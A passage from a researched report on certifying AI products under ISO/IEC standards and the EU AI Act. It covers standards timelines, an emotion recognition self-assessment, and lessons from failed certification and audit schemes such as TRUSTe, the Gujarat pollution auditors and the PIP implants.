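The researchers found the catalogue thorough but slow to use, though they don't report how many hours it took. Some questions were nearly identical, and there was little guidance on answering them. The catalogue also concentrates on documents and never directly requires the assessor to examine code. This lets a supplier keep its code secret, but the assessor has to rely on what the developers chose to measure and write down. A catalogue from the public audit offices of five European countries groups related questions and might be quicker to use, but the researchers expected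 it to require more expertise.

### What testing the system revealed

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald continued their work in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). They rebuilt, tested and improved the emotion recognition system, then repeated the assessment of reliability and fairness. They found it easier to produce good documentation during this work than to reconstruct it for a system several years old.

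The rebuilt version only approximated the original. It classified 53.88 per cent of the validation images correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four equally common emotions. But it assigned a probability of only about 27 per cent to the emotion it chose, close to the 25 per cent that an even split across the four emotions would give.

The researchers confirmed this with entropy, a measure of how evenly a system spreads its probabilities:

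entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

The rebuilt system's entropy was 1.38, close to the maximum of ln(4), or about 1.386, which occurs when all four probabilities are equal. Nothing in the original documents' accuracy figures indicated this.

The low confidence may partly come from how the researchers converted the system's four outputs into probabilities, because the training method rewarded the right proportions among those outputs regardless of their overall size. It would still be a serious defect in a product that relies on confidence. A claims chatbot that is almost equally unsure about every ruling can't use its confidence to decide which claims to pass to an employee.

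The researchers then built a larger network and added a third collection of photographs. They also trained the system on altered images that imitated poor lighting, blur and head coverings. The results improved:

| Measure | Rebuilt version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in the chosen emotion | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the change in images, because the researchers evaluated the improved version on the new collection. If 78.7 per cent is the average confidence over all answers, it should match the share of correct answers, which was only 68.19 per cent. By that measure, the improved version was somewhat overconfident, whereas the earlier one had been far too unsure.

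### Where the pass marks came from

The improved system passed for reliability because its accuracy was above a minimum of 60 per cent. The paper doesn't explain why the minimum was 60. The same system would have failed with a minimum of 70 per cent. A low minimum may be reasonable for an art installation, where a mistake means a visitor sees a different scene, but a buyer with another use in mind would learn very little from the word "passed".

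To assess fairness, the researchers compared the system's accuracy across groups. They had no information from the people photographed, so they estimated each person's gender, race and age with software. Errors in those estimates would affect the comparison. The system was right for 69.78 per cent of female faces and 66.22 per cent of male faces. Accuracy was nearly 70 per cent for white people, 67 per cent for Asian people and 62 per cent for African Americans. The paper calls these gaps acceptable but states no maximum acceptable gap.

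For people aged 70 or over, accuracy was 45.61 per cent, at least 22 percentage points lower than for younger people. The researchers couldn't find more photographs of this group and did not consider it the main audience for the installation. They acknowledge that the problem would have to be solved before the system is certified for other uses. Yet they conclude overall that the gaps were "within acceptable bounds across all tested categories". If they had applied the 60 per cent minimum to each age group, the system would have failed. A care home that saw only a fairness certificate would not know that the system gets most of its residents' emotions wrong.

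The researchers openly state that they assessed their own system. They call the result self-certification, but in ISO/IEC's vocabulary it is a declaration. An independent assessor might have questioned the 60 per cent limit or refused to accept the result for older people. The catalogue could not settle either question, because those who apply it set the criteria.

Autischer and colleagues don't claim that their system complies with the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and it doesn't replace the legal procedure for high-risk systems. An employer could still break the law by using a system that met every criterion in the catalogue, because the EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

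## How long do the steps take, and must they come in order?

ISO and IEC published their AI vocabulary in July 2022, and DAkkS expects their guidance on certification schemes, ISO/IEC 42007, in late 2027. Anyone who waits for all the international documents before certifying an AI product will have waited more than five years from the publication of the vocabulary. The European Union instead set a date for legal requirements before the standards behind them existed, and in 2026 it had to postpone the main date by 16 months.

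### Five documents in five years

| Document | What it provides | Publication | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | July 2022 | – |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model | June 2023 | 11 months |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Guidance on evaluation | Early 2024 | About 7 months |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Rules for bodies that certify AI management systems | July 2025 | About 18 months |
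| ISO/IEC 42007 | Guidance on certification schemes | Expected in late 2027 | About 28 months |

The committees worked on several documents at once, although the publication dates suggest that each step waited for the one before. National standards bodies were already voting on a draft of the quality model in July 2022, the month the vocabulary came out. The 11 months between the two publications cover only the time from that vote to the finished standard.

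Practice didn't always wait for the documents either, since the first certificates for AI management systems came before ISO/IEC 42006.

None of the five documents sets limits for a particular product, so scheme owners will still have to decide how many errors are too many.

Updating a standard can also take years. The second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is due about four years after the first.

### Where the time goes

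ISO/IEC 42007 had a 38-page working draft by June 2024. ISO/IEC registered it as a project that November and opened the vote on the committee draft a year later.

| Stage of ISO/IEC 42007 | Date | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and working draft | June 2024 | – |
| Registration as a project | 14 November 2024 | 5 months |
| Start of the committee vote | 20 November 2025 | 12 months |
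| Draft for public comment | August 2026 | 9 months |
| Expected publication | Late 2027 | About 15 months |

National standards bodies vote on an ISO standard up to four times. First they decide whether to start the project, which usually takes 12 weeks. They then have at least eight weeks to comment on the committee draft. The third vote, called the enquiry, lasts 12 weeks and is open to all national bodies, many of which also ask the public in their country for comments. A draft passes the enquiry if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the drafters then make technical changes, a final vote of eight weeks follows.

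These votes add up to about 40 weeks, less than a quarter of the time that ISO/IEC 42007 will probably need. Halving every voting period would save less than five months. Most of the remaining time goes into writing, translation and answering comments. Each vote can produce conflicting objections, as when some specialists wanted the scheme guidance to rely on management systems and others wanted it to ignore them. The drafters have to find wording that enough countries will accept, and the next vote may reopen the question.

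### A legal date before the standards

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity once the EU cites it in the Official Journal. If a supplier follows the standard, an authority that doubts the product has to show that the product breaks the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested such standards for the AI Act, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and quality management.

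In May 2023, 14 months before the EU published the AI Act, the European Commission asked CEN and its sister organisation for electrical standards, CENELEC, to write standards for it. The drafters therefore began work while the law's text could still change. Their first deadline was April 2025. That month, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the work was behind schedule and would probably continue into 2026. The Commission later renewed the request to take account of the final Act.

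Official sources give different dates for the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, gives August 2025, while slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026. The later date is more plausible, because CEN and CENELEC had already announced they would need until 2026. Most of the standards were not ready by either date.

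Part of the delay comes from the size of the task. The joint committee, JTC 21, is among the largest and most diverse in European standardisation, according to Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has followed the work closely. The committee also couldn't simply adopt existing international standards. The Commission found, for example, that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the Act requires. Smith adds that the EU is asking for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". Committees are good at choosing between methods that work, but they can't decide how to measure something before researchers know how to measure it.

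The table shows the main dates, including those still to come.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act; CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| June 2025 | The Commission renews its request |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC complete a draft of EN 18286, on quality management |
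| March 2026 | A Dutch council accredits DEKRA and BSI for biometric AI |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | A law postponing the high-risk rules takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 begins to give a presumption of conformity |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses such as biometrics and hiring |
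| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates. It took effect six days before the original deadline. Its preamble lists the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities among the reasons for the change. Suppliers would otherwise have had to meet requirements without agreed technical ways of doing so, at a much higher cost.

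A supplier that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the postponed date can keep selling the same design afterwards without further certification. The rules apply once it significantly changes the design. That may happen quickly with a chatbot, but a face recognition system built into a gate could stay the same for years.

### The first harmonised standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *prEN 18286* (2025), dates from October 2025, and the final version came out nine months later, in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that month that the standard "changes everything" and called it the first harmonised standard for the Act. It did not yet give a presumption of conformity, because the Commission first has to check whether a standard reflects the law. The standard was then cited in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital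 Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

EN 18286 took three years and two months from the Commission's request to adoption. ISO/IEC 42007, which has no legal deadline, is likely to take only slightly longer, about three and a half years. The comparison is rough because the European drafters had to wait for the final text of the Act, but it gives little reason to think that a legal deadline makes a standard arrive sooner. Without the deadline, though, a European standard on this subject might not have been written at all.

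EN 18286 is also the standard least affected by missing measurands. It specifies how a supplier should organise its procedures and records, and two auditors can check these without agreeing on how to count a wrong answer. The standards for accuracy and robustness were still in development in October 2026.

CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several of the remaining standards may not arrive until April 2027. EN 18286 took another three months to reach the Official Journal. If the others take as long, suppliers will have them by July or August 2027, four or five months before the rules apply. In that time a supplier has to study the standards, change its product, test it and prepare the documentation. Some governments have called for a freeze on parts of the Act, and the Commission is drafting interim guidelines in case the standards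 are late again.

### Who assesses a high-risk system

The AI Act has two main routes for the high-risk uses it lists. In one, internal control, the supplier checks its own procedures and product. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, describes this as internal checks, document reviews and a complete technical file. In ISO/IEC 17000 terms, the result is a declaration.

Under the second route, a notified body assesses the supplier's quality management and technical documentation. A notified body is an assessment body that an EU state has designated for this work.

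For most listed uses, such as hiring, the supplier has to follow internal control. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can need a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a supplier of a biometric system can choose either route if it applies harmonised standards covering the Act's requirements for the system. If such standards don't exist and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, the supplier must go to a notified body. The Digital Omnibus has since amended this article, but the changes its preamble describes concern AI in regulated products.

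Every supplier of a high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessor until there are standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which include accuracy and robustness. EN 18286 does not let these suppliers use internal control instead, because it mainly covers quality management under Article 17, and the choice depends on the requirements for the system itself in Articles 8 to 15.

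This rule sensibly aims to stop suppliers from interpreting vague requirements alone in their own favour. But it makes independent assessment compulsory when assessors have the fewest standards to assess against. Notified bodies could also lose business once the standards are complete, because some suppliers will then choose to assess themselves.

The insurer can expect little from either route. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing for life and health insurance but not advice on home insurance claims, so the claims chatbot is probably not on it. Even if the chatbot were listed, its supplier would assess it internally. The Commission can extend the second route to other listed uses, but it must consider whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

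### What DEKRA and BSI can assess against

Two companies prepared for this work early. The German testing company DEKRA announced in March 2026 that it was the first body accredited to assess biometric systems under the AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. BSI followed on 24 March with what it calls a "temporary accreditation". Both accreditations come from the Dutch Accreditation Council and cover systems that identify people at a distance, recognise emotions, or sort people by physical or behavioural traits.

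Accreditation alone doesn't entitle a company to issue certificates under the Act. According to the Digital Omnibus, only bodies that a state has designated can carry out these assessments, and only for the types of system their designation covers. BSI's announcement mentions the accreditation but no designation.

When they received their accreditations, the two companies had no harmonised standard for any of the Act's requirements. They could rely on the legal text, the assessment procedure in an annex to the Act, older standards for biometrics and their own methods. Since October they have also had EN 18286 for the quality management part of the assessment. According to VDE, another European standard, prEN 18285, will provide a framework for the assessment itself, but it is still in preparation.

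For systems that identify people, assessors can use well-established measures, such as how often a system wrongly matches a face with someone on a list. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so assessors can differ on what error rate to accept. Suppose a stadium uses cameras to recognise banned fans, and 50,000 people attend a match. One assessor might accept a system that wrongly flags 1 visitor in 10,000, or about five people per match, and another might accept 1 in 1,000, or about 50 people. Both assessors could issue a certificate and defend it under the Act.

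Emotion recognition is harder because experts may not agree on the right answer for a photograph. The researchers in Graz chose their own minimum of 60 per cent when they assessed an emotion recognition system, and DEKRA and BSI will have to make similar choices. Their accreditation can show that they have suitable staff and procedures, but not that the minimums they choose are right, because there is no agreed minimum to compare them with.

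The early accreditations still have some value. In each assessment, the assessor will have to decide what "appropriate" means for an actual product, and those decisions could help JTC 21, the committee writing the standards. The assessors would have to publish their limits, or at least share them with the committee. If they all keep their limits as trade secrets, only their own clients will benefit from the experience.

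### The case for keeping to the order

Some documents can't be finished before the ones they depend on. The quality model, for example, takes its definitions from the vocabulary. The EU also plans further standards for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Digital Omnibus, these should build on the harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal. As of October 2026, only one has been cited, so the drafters of the product standards have very little to build on.

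The stronger argument is that haste can make a bad measure permanent. Suppose a scheme for claims chatbots adopts the first test set it can find, a collection of disputed claims. Only a quarter of the claims in it are valid, compared with three-quarters in practice. The scheme counts all errors together and allows an error rate of up to 3.5 per cent.

| | Original chatbot | Stricter chatbot |
|---|---|---|
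| Valid claims wrongly rejected | 10% | 12% |
| Invalid claims wrongly accepted | 2% | 0.5% |
| Error rate in the test | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Error rate in real use | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

The original chatbot fails a test that was meant to reduce errors, so its supplier makes it reject more claims. The new version passes, but with 100,000 customers a year, it gives about 1,100 more wrong answers than the original.

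If the measure is in an international standard, correcting it could take years. By then suppliers have designed their products around the test, laboratories have bought equipment for it, and certified companies have a reason to resist a change that might make them lose their certificates. If a law refers to the standard, the mistake is even harder to correct. Supporters of strict order would rather have no measure than risk these consequences, at least until researchers have tried the measure on many products.

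Speed can also reduce scrutiny. *Speed vs Safety*, published by the international law firm CMS in November 2025, reported that CEN and CENELEC had adopted exceptional measures to finish the AI standards sooner, including fewer stages. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated debates over working methods, participation and governance, and sees in them a tension between meeting the legal deadline and getting the technical content right. A year after the measures were adopted, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how the standards are made. Openness matters because whoever sets an error limit decides how many people will receive wrong answers, and a skipped stage may have been those people's only chance to object.

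### The case for starting early

Supporters of an early start reply that the general procedures for certification largely exist, as Kuch and Kirmes found, and that practical tests are better than committee discussion for learning how to fill the remaining gaps. Singapore's pilot showed how hard it is to choose what to test, and Korean testers of ordinary software used their experience to propose improvements to ISO's measures.

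A pilot for the claims chatbot would produce this kind of knowledge within weeks. Two lawyers marking 400 replies will soon find that they disagree on cases where the customer left out an important detail. The people writing the scheme can then add a rule for those cases. A committee that hasn't seen any replies might spend a year defining a wrong answer without noticing the problem.

Waiting also does harm. Buyers choose a chatbot now whether or not a certificate exists, and without independent tests they have to rely on what suppliers tell them. Suppose a simple but sound test would lead a supplier to reduce its chatbot's error rate from 8 to 5 per cent. An insurer with 100,000 customers a year would then give 3,000 fewer wrong answers a year. If the insurer instead waits the three and a half years that ISO/IEC 42007 takes, its customers will receive about 10,500 wrong answers that the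 test would have prevented.

The calculation depends on the test being sound. An unsound test can have the opposite effect, as the example of the stricter chatbot shows, so an early test needs to be compared with real use. In that example, a few hundred randomly chosen live conversations would probably have been enough to show that the chatbot was wrong much more often than 3.4 per cent of the time.

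### What has to wait, and for what

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A scheme does need every link before it issues its first certificate, but its owner doesn't have to wait for ISO to publish the missing measures and limits. The owner can write them, as the Spanish laboratory did for software. The links also don't have to be finished in order. If trying out a measure shows that a definition is unclear, the owner can go back and change it.

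Steps that are hard to reverse should wait. A test report that uses a provisional measure does little damage if the measure turns out to be poor, provided the report describes the test and gives the figures, because the next report can use a better measure. A voluntary certificate is harder to correct, because buyers may remember the mark and forget the test behind it. A presumption of conformity in law is harder still to correct, because it shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. On this view, a new measure should be used in test reports for some time before it is used to award voluntary certificates, and in voluntary certificates before it becomes part of the law.

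The EU started at the other end of this sequence, with binding requirements and a deadline. It had good reason to, because a badly designed hiring system can harm people whether or not a committee has finished its work. A law can also require accuracy in general terms and leave the details for later. But the deadline was credible only if the details were ready on time, which legislators could not control.

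### Ways to shorten the path

Drafting and comments take most of the time, so the biggest savings would have to come there. In 2025, NIST began a pilot project to prepare "zero drafts" on subjects that include AI testing. NIST collects ideas from a wide group of people, writes a fairly complete text, and offers it to standards bodies as a starting point. This should help a committee that would otherwise start without a draft, but the gain may be modest. ISO/IEC 42007 already had a long working draft in June 2024 and still took 17 months to reach its committee vote. That draft left many cells and sections blank, so a better one might have moved faster, but a committee that starts from a zero draft still has to resolve its disagreements.

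Paying experts for their time is a less obvious option. Many people who write standards also have another job. According to the Commission, the StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts in information technology standards. That is roughly €8,000 each, enough for some travel and a few weeks of work. Giving more money to fewer people might speed up the most important drafts, and could pay for experts from consumer groups, who seldom have an employer willing to send them.

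When a subject is still developing, ISO and IEC can also publish a technical specification instead of a full standard. They can then skip the enquiry among all national bodies and the final vote, which would save about 20 weeks of voting and a round of comments. ISO reviews a specification after three years, compared with five for a standard, which suits measures that may soon need correction. But a European specification can't give a presumption of conformity. A shorter procedure also doesn't supply missing knowledge, and ISO/IEC TS 25058, a technical specification, still leaves out exact measurements and thresholds.

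In the EU, the Commission can write common specifications if the committee doesn't deliver the standards, and suppliers that follow those specifications get a presumption of conformity. A spokesperson told Kroet (2025) in April 2025 that the Commission might offer "alternative solutions". The guidelines it has since begun to draft would be quicker to produce, but suppliers that follow them get no such presumption. With either option, Commission officials, rather than the committee, would have to decide how to measure robustness and which error rate to accept, and fewer engineers would be involved.

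Using existing assessors can also save time. Notified bodies that already examine products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They can also apply for designation under the AI Act through a simpler procedure. The 18 months end in January 2028, half a year before the rules for those products apply, so the arrangement helps suppliers that want an early assessment. The bodies will need designation under the AI Act by the time most assessments are needed.

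Regulatory sandboxes could contribute more to the measures themselves. In a sandbox, a supplier develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, sometimes with real users. A regulator could use one to try a draft limit on several products and see which fail. Under the AI Act, the authority writes a report at the end, and notified bodies should take it into account to speed up their assessment. The Digital Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies, and extends the rules for tests in real conditions to more types of product.

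Several of the standards should be ready by April 2027, but member states have until 2 August 2027 to open at least one sandbox each. Unless some countries start much earlier, the sandboxes will open too late to improve the first editions and can only inform later revisions.

The European Commission has also proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012, as Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late for the standards that suppliers need by December 2027.

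### Can standards keep up with new models?

Work on the part of the ISO/IEC 42119 series that covers testing text generators began in September 2025. If that part takes as long from registration to publication as ISO/IEC 42007, it will appear around September 2028, almost six years after the release of ChatGPT. Standards bodies cannot respond to each new model through a procedure that includes a 12-week public enquiry.

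An international standard can stay current if its drafters separate what changes slowly from what changes quickly. The rule for calculating a margin of error will be the same for next year's models. The definition of a wrong answer about home insurance depends on the policy and on what the customer wrote, so it should also still apply when the model changes. Test claims become less useful much sooner because suppliers may train on them, and lists of known tricks for misleading a chatbot also go out of date quickly. The standard could contain the slow parts and require the scheme owner to renew the others, for example by replacing the test claims every year.

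ITU's 2020 standard for neural network processors shows the risk of mixing the two, because it names a specific model and set of images. As developers move to other models, laboratories can still repeat the test, but the result becomes less relevant to buyers.

Even with a well-designed standard, each product still has to be reassessed when it changes substantially. The AI Act requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the supplier planned in advance and described in the technical documentation. A supplier could describe how its system will learn from corrected claims, within stated limits on its error rate. It could hardly do the same for a switch to another company's unreleased language model, because it doesn't know how that model will behave.

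Testing each new version therefore limits certification more than writing the standard does. A supplier that changes its model every month needs a test that takes days. Most of the testing time for the claims chatbot goes to lawyers marking its answers. Automated judges could shorten this, if they make far fewer mistakes than the chatbot.

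## When does a certificate mislead instead of inform?

A certificate misleads when buyers who trust it end up with worse products than buyers who ignore it. This happened with a well-known privacy seal for websites. Other schemes have failed because the client chose a lenient assessor, or because nobody tested the product. Schemes that start in a hurry are especially prone to these problems, some of which also affected schemes that had years to prepare. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI because AI certificates are still new.

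### Requirements that almost anyone can meet

TRUSTe, an American organisation, certified how websites handled personal data. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) cites a report that TRUSTe initially had no substantive requirements and that a site only needed to have a privacy policy. A site could have qualified with a policy that allowed it to sell its customers' addresses. Some of TRUSTe's later rules repeated what American law already required, such as a way to unsubscribe from emails.

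Labels for ethical AI can also mislead. Gornet and Maxwell describe small companies that award them based on questionnaires or audits, often without publishing the criteria. These labels are quick to set up and give buyers some guidance while there are no official standards, but a company can use one to sell its products without changing its practices. Gornet and Maxwell also warn that a precise-sounding requirement can create a false sense of protection. A supplier required to study the impact of its system may still overlook a serious harm, or find one and do too little about it.

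Davis and colleagues cite research which found that many so-called AI audits lack the independent oversight that is normal for audits in other industries. Critics call it "audit washing" when a weak audit is used to make a product look trustworthy.

A scheme's owner can prevent misleading certificates by publishing requirements that a product can fail, then checking that bad products do fail. Before launching a scheme for claims chatbots, the owner could build a chatbot that gets 10 per cent of claims wrong and submit it under an invented company name. If the certifier approves it, the requirements or the checks are too weak. This test would cost far less than finding the problem after 50 suppliers have received certificates.

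### Weak products may want the label most

Unknown or distrusted suppliers have more to gain from a certificate than suppliers with a good reputation, who may not need one. If the checks are weak, certified products can therefore be worse on average than uncertified ones, an effect economists call adverse selection.

Edelman looked for this effect among about half a million of the most visited websites. He compared the certifiers' membership lists with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that websites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

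| Group of websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. One site with the seal offered "free" gifts, and registering there led to 485 emails a week. The association remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he included only sites with forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

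TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared, replying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims can be true even if the seal attracted worse websites, since an applicant can improve and still be worse than the average site that never applied.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor didn't measure what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's privacy seal had no rule about email volume or spyware, so the study doesn't show that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. But Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that users treated the seal as a general sign of good business practices, and those users would have been misled.

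For a certificate to be good news about a product, reliable products have to receive it more often than unreliable ones:

P(certified | reliable) > P(certified | unreliable)

Both probabilities depend on which chatbots are submitted for certification as well as on which pass. Suppose there are 100 reliable and 100 unreliable chatbots. Most suppliers of the reliable ones are already well known and do not apply, so only 20 reliable chatbots are tested, and 19 pass. Of the unreliable ones, 60 are tested and 30 pass. The test passes 95 per cent of the reliable chatbots it is given and only half of the unreliable ones, but 19 of the 49 certified chatbots are reliable, or 39 per cent, compared with 81 of the 151 uncertified ones, or 54 per cent. Certified chatbots would be more likely to be reliable than uncertified ones only if fewer than 19 of the 60 unreliable chatbots tested passed.

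One remedy is a stricter test. BBBOnLine, a programme of the Better Business Bureaus, examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members were more trustworthy than other websites, but with only three untrustworthy sites, the difference was not statistically significant. The extra work also caused a backlog. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates in total on its website, and the programme later closed to new applicants.

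Another remedy is to get more good suppliers to apply. If large insurers required the certificate in their tenders, well-known suppliers would need it too. In the example, if all 200 chatbots applied and the pass rates stayed the same, 95 reliable and 50 unreliable ones would pass, so 66 per cent of certified chatbots would be reliable.

### The client chooses and pays the assessor

Certifiers usually depend on fees from the companies they assess. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this can distort their reports and what can be done about it. Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants that could cause serious pollution to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and report their measurements to the state regulator.

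On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Each audit team needed members with degrees in relevant subjects and had to renew its certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

In practice, plants could shop for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, much less than proper measurements would have cost at most plants, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years, randomly assigning 233 of 473 plants to it and leaving the rest under the usual one.

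| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per plant | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected auditors | Unannounced, for 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

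The repeat measurements came from engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also visited plants audited under the usual arrangement, to check the accuracy of the ordinary reports. In those reports, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

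Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from accurate reports.

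Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, and they reported higher pollution where somebody else chose them, paid them and checked their work. Differences in character or skill between firms therefore don't explain the result.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. For instance, if auditors are paid more but nobody checks them, they can still invent the readings. The cleaner air also depended on a regulator that could close a plant, which a voluntary certification scheme can't do.

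A scheme for chatbots could copy most of this. Suppliers would pay a fixed fee to the scheme owner, who would assign a laboratory at random and have a second one repeat some of the tests. The larger the penalty for a false pass, the fewer tests need repeating. Suppose a laboratory earns an extra €10,000 in repeat business each time it passes a bad chatbot, and a repeat test always exposes a false pass. If the owner has one test in five repeated, a laboratory that cheats loses money on average once the penalty is above €50,000. If the owner has only one in twenty repeated, the penalty has to be above €200,000.

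The owner also has to allow for chance. If a chatbot's true error rate is 0.7 per cent, two honest laboratories that each check 2,546 answers will each find about 18 errors on average, but their counts will differ by 12 or more about once in 20 comparisons. A single gap of that size is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but the evidence is much stronger if one laboratory finds fewer errors than the other in nearly every repeated test.

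### Allegations about compliance certificates in 2026

The best-known recent dispute over hollow certificates concerns information security, not the quality of AI products. Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sold software to help companies prove they met security standards. According to the business magazine Inc., Delve promised that its AI agents would get companies through certification in days instead of weeks or months. One of its founders said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers.

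In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without real checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusations concern two common documents, the ISO 27001 certificate and an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, known as a SOC 2 report. Captain Compliance, which itself sells compliance services, reports in *The Delve Scandal* that the whistleblower relied on hundreds of leaked draft reports in which the auditors' conclusions had allegedly been written in advance. It also reports that Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it.

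These accusations don't establish that any particular customer's certificate was false, but they describe a conflict of interest like the one in Gujarat. If the company that sells the preparation also finds the auditor, an auditor who raises problems may get no more clients from that company. The low price is another similarity. Captain Compliance puts it at $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of several certificates and reports, far below what established auditors charge. Better software can lower the price, but a buyer should ask how many hours a qualified person spent on the audit.

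IANS warns that liability may fall on companies that relied on flawed certifications. An insurer that gave a supplier access to its customers' data because of a certificate would still have to explain a data leak to those customers.

### Checks that miss the product

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants that needed a notified body's approval under EU law. TÜV Rheinland assessed its quality system and the design documents. But PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead of the gel named in those documents. By the time French inspectors discovered this in 2010, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

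TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or had any implants tested. One of the patients sued, arguing that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if there were signs that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

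A chatbot supplier could commit a similar fraud by passing the test with an expensive language model and then serving customers with a cheaper one. An audit of the supplier's procedures might not detect this, for the same reason that a management certificate doesn't show how well a product works. The supplier could show the auditor orderly records for the expensive model and hide the invoices for the cheaper one.

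WSGR's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a former manager in December 2025 with falsely claiming that her employer had the security controls the government required, and with hiding deficiencies from auditors. The charge does not establish that she did this, but even honest auditors can reach the wrong conclusion if they see only what the client shows them.

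An approval can also become misleading without fraud. Davis and colleagues describe the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. One of the main causes was a control software update that Boeing deployed without adequate review. Aviation has had demanding independent checks for decades, so experience with such checks doesn't prevent this failure on its own.

After the PIP scandal, the EU made surprise visits compulsory. Under its current rules for medical devices, notified bodies must make one at least every five years and test samples of the product. A chatbot is much easier to check by surprise, because a laboratory can put claims to it every week from ordinary customer accounts. This works only if the supplier cannot recognise the laboratory's accounts.

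### An audit duty that employers can avoid

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of some software used in hiring and promotion. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most often selected group

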